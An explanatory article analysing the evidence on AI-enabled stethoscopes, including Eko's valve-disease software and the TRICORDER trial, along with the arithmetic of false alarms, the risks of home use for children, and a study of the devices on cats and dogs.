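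The 13 cases also leave out valve disease that makes no audible murmur. The Hospitalist covered what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same study, with 368 patients. The software detected 94.1 percent of patients with audible valve disease and the doctor detected 41.2 percent, which fits 16 and 7 of 17 patients. But the software flagged 22 patients with undiagnosed valve disease, so at least five of them had no murmur that the experts could hear.

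Silent disease may be more common than these figures suggest. *Heart murmurs in the general population* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in Tromsø, Norway. About one in five had significant valve disease and almost one in four had a murmur, but only 28.5 percent of those with a murmur had significant disease. At these rates, a perfect murmur detector would flag roughly 240 of every 1,000 people, about 170 of whom would have no significant valve disease. It would miss about 130 of the 200 people with significant disease. Everyone with aortic narrowing had a systolic murmur, so the people missed would have other valve problems.

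This may help explain why accuracy varies so much between studies. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* cites another study in which Eko's murmur software had a sensitivity of 39 percent and a specificity of 82 percent for valve disease. Results for aortic narrowing alone are better and come from more patients. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a different system that combines sound with an ECG. The system detected 92.9 percent of 70 cases (confidence interval about 84 to 98 percent), and its specificity was 87.9 percent among the other 881 patients.

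Eko had a large role in the 357-patient study. The Hospitalist reports that the company funded the earlier analysis, and *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection* identifies the study's senior author as Eko's director of medical affairs. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze interviewed Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation, who called for independent research because several authors were current or former Eko employees. She also noted that the doctors had not used the digital stethoscope themselves. Busy doctors may make worse recordings than trained coordinators with more time.

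### More cases, more scans

Suppose doctors examine 1,000 people, and both methods perform as they did in the study. The results depend on how many people have valve disease with an audible murmur:

| Share with disease | Method | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ordinary stethoscope | 5 | 5 | 44 |
| 1% | Software | 9 | 1 | 130 |
| 5% | Ordinary stethoscope | 23 | 27 | 42 |
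| 5% | Software | 46 | 4 | 124 |
| 10% | Ordinary stethoscope | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| 10% | Software | 92 | 8 | 118 |

If 5 percent of patients have audible disease, the software finds 23 more cases and raises about 83 more false alarms, or 3.6 for each extra case. At 1 percent, there are about 19 extra false alarms for each extra case, and at 10 percent there are fewer than two. In the study, 13 of 357 patients, or 3.6 percent, had audible disease.

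These figures are rough because the number of cases was small. Given the confidence intervals, the software might find from 32 to 50 of the 50 cases at 5 percent, and the doctors from 10 to 37.

A press release from the European Society of Cardiology (2026) describes the loss of specificity as minor and reports the researchers' view that earlier detection balances the risk of more false positives. That is reasonable where scans are easy to get. But if a clinic has only 100 scans available, most of the software's advantage disappears until the clinic can scan everyone flagged. With ordinary stethoscopes, doctors flag 65 people, and scanning them all would confirm 23 cases. The software flags 170 people, and scanning 100 of them at random would confirm about 27 cases.

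The comparison also depends on how accurate the doctors are. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* reports that general practitioners have a sensitivity of 44 percent for significant valve disease, close to that of the doctors in the study, but a specificity of only 69 percent. At 5 percent prevalence, they would raise about 295 false alarms per 1,000 people. Compared with these doctors, the software could find more disease and lead to fewer unneeded scans.

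### The TRICORDER trial

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving doctors an AI-enabled stethoscope changed how many patients they diagnosed. They randomly assigned 96 of 205 UK general practices to receive Eko stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 to continue as usual. The device recorded 15 seconds of heart sound and ECG. Three programs then checked for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) and valve disease.

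After 12 months, the practices with the device had not diagnosed more heart failure than those without it. Their diagnosis rate was 0.94 times that of the other practices (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The main outcome counted every type of heart failure, including types in which the heart still pumps strongly, which the software was not designed to detect.

Doctors also used the device very little. Its 972 users performed 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each, in practices with 701,933 registered patients. The device reached fewer than 2 percent of those patients, even if none was examined twice. According to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026), 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. Kelshiker said that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic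 health records.

Patients examined with the device did have more diagnoses than similar patients in the other practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, quotes the ratios:

| Diagnosis | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

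Lumley points out that this is no longer a randomised comparison. The researchers randomised practices, but the trial's protocol, published under the same title, let clinicians choose which patients to examine with the device. A doctor is more likely to use it when a patient is breathless or has an irregular pulse, and such patients are more likely to receive a heart diagnosis whatever stethoscope the doctor uses. The comparison patients needed only one face-to-face consultation, which could have been for a problem unrelated to the heart, such as a sore knee.

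The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but records may not show why a doctor was worried. Suppose doctors would diagnose heart failure in 4 percent of breathless patients and 1 percent of otherwise similar patients, whether or not they used the device. If half the patients examined with the device are breathless but only a tenth of the comparison patients are, the diagnosis rates are 2.5 and 1.3 percent, a ratio of 1.9 even though the device had no effect on diagnosis.

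Lumley notes that the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their health records, which adds to the doubt. A reader, Florian Klinglmueller, quotes the paper's statement that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

The randomised result gives a rough check on whether the device multiplied heart failure diagnoses by 2.33 among the 12,725 people examined with it. Medcalf reports 1,342 heart failure diagnoses for these practices in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. If the examined patients had average risk, a ratio of 2.33 would add about 32 diagnoses, an increase of about 2 percent, which is too small for the trial to detect. If they had three times the average risk, it would add about 97 diagnoses, or 7 percent. The trial's confidence interval allows an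 increase of at most 2 percent, so the true benefit to examined patients may be smaller than the ratio suggests.

Eko and its supporters usually emphasise the larger figures. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) opens with the gains but specifies that they apply to patients examined with the device. *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection* presents the same gains as the results of a large randomised study and does not mention that there was no overall increase.

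### False alarms in TRICORDER

About two thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to Galvin (2025) in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*. Digital Health reports that doctors confirmed this with a further blood test or heart scan, and that the false alarms could cause needless anxiety and tests.

Whether a one-in-three success rate is good depends on the patients. For someone with breathlessness and swollen ankles, a blood test is worth doing for a one-in-three chance of finding heart failure. For people without symptoms, the chance would be lower. If their odds of heart failure before the examination were a quarter as high, only about one in nine of those flagged would have it. National Health Executive reports that the researchers recommend the device for patients with symptoms, not for routine checks.

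Missed cases may be a bigger problem. In his comment, Klinglmueller puts the software's sensitivity in the trial at 20 to 40 percent and its specificity above 90 percent, but he could not find how the researchers determined who had each disease. If the sensitivity is that low, a clear result should not reassure anyone with symptoms.

### How doctors respond to the software

Rosalie McDonough, the valve study's senior author, says in the European Society of Cardiology's release that doctors must still use their own clinical judgement. How they use it can matter as much as the software's accuracy. The table takes the example of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 5 percent, and assumes that the doctor and the software make independent errors:

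| When the doctor orders a scan | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor hears a murmur | 23 | 42 |
| The software reports one | 46 | 124 |
| Either detects one | 48 | 161 |
| Both detect one | 21 | 5 |

A doctor who acts on a flag only after hearing the murmur finds slightly fewer cases than a doctor without the software. The software flags about 144 people in whom the doctor hears no murmur, and roughly one in six of them has valve disease. Failing to hear a murmur on a second listen is a poor reason to overrule a flag, because the doctor tends to miss these murmurs. Faint murmurs are hard for both the doctor and the software to detect, so in practice they would miss more of the same patients than the table assumes.

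Little direct evidence shows how doctors respond when stethoscope software is wrong. Trials of other medical software show that an alert helps only when it changes what happens next. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which software that reads ECGs raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6 to 2.1 percent of patients. In another trial, a program searched health records for signs of dementia. The program alone did not increase diagnoses or the share of patients who had a diagnostic assessment, but combining it with a patient questionnaire raised diagnoses from 12.4 to 15.4 percent.

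These trials counted diagnoses, so they do not show how often doctors followed a wrong alert or were reassured by a wrong "normal" result. A direct test would compare doctors' decisions with and without the software, using recordings for which some of its results are wrong.

### Children and home recordings

Software that analyzes children's heart sounds can make a dangerous error by wrongly reporting a harmless murmur. *StethAid* (2023) describes a stethoscope system for children that identifies Still's murmur, a common innocent murmur, with a sensitivity of 91.9 percent and a specificity of 92.6 percent. The software wrongly identified Still's murmur in 7.4 percent of the children who did not have it. Because a positive result is reassuring, this error could delay treatment if the child has a heart defect. A false negative sends a healthy child to a cardiologist.

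A patient with a normal result can still be ill, even when the software classifies the sound correctly. *Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease* notes that some children's heart defects produce no murmur. Similarly, some pneumonia produces no crackles or wheezes.

These errors may matter more at home, where no clinician sees the result before the family acts on it. In September, Withings (2026) announced StethO Sense, a paid service for parents that analyses heart and lung sounds recorded with its BeamO device. A parent may record a child many times, and each recording is another chance of a false alarm. For wheezes, *StethAid* had a specificity of 84.4 percent. If a home system did equally well and its errors were independent, ten recordings of a healthy child would produce at least one false alarm 82 percent of the time. In reality, false alarms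 might recur in a child with noisy breathing and never occur in another child.

False reassurance is the greater danger. A parent who sees a child struggling to breathe might wait until morning because an app found no wheeze. Parents are also likely to use the device when the child is ill and crying, which makes it harder to get a usable recording. A home system should therefore list the symptoms that need urgent care whatever the recording shows, and give no result when the sound quality is too poor.

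### A human stethoscope used on cats and dogs

Researchers at North Carolina State University tested the Core 500, which Eko designed for people, on 54 dogs and 51 cats at a teaching hospital in 2025, according to Improve International's *Study highlights limitations of human AI stethoscope use in cats*. The software detected only two of 22 murmurs in cats, a sensitivity of 9.1 percent (confidence interval 1 to 29 percent). In dogs, its sensitivity was 86.8 percent, according to Vet Candy's *The AI Stethoscope Heard a Murmur*.

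Of the 51 cats, 22 (43 percent) had a murmur. After a "no murmur" result, the chance that a cat had one was still at least 41 percent, so the result was almost useless. Wevolver's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Can Miss the Beat in Pets* (2026), a reprint of the university's announcement, says that final-year veterinary students matched the device and experienced clinicians outperformed it. The study shows how badly a model can fail on patients unlike those in its training data, but not how well the software works on people.

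### What approval and incident reports leave out

All three programs in TRICORDER had regulatory approval. In the United States, makers of such software generally get clearance by showing that it is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. They do not usually have to show that patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

Incident reports can reveal problems after a product is on sale, but they are likely to miss many of these errors. OECD's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Misdiagnoses Heart Conditions in Pets* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, concerns the North Carolina study. Researchers found those errors because clinicians examined every animal independently. In ordinary care, a doctor who finds a patient's valve disease years later may not know that software had missed the murmur.

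Health services could look for missed cases by linking every result, including negative ones, to later diagnoses. They would need to store results in the patient's health record automatically, which would also remove one of the reasons practices in TRICORDER stopped using the device.
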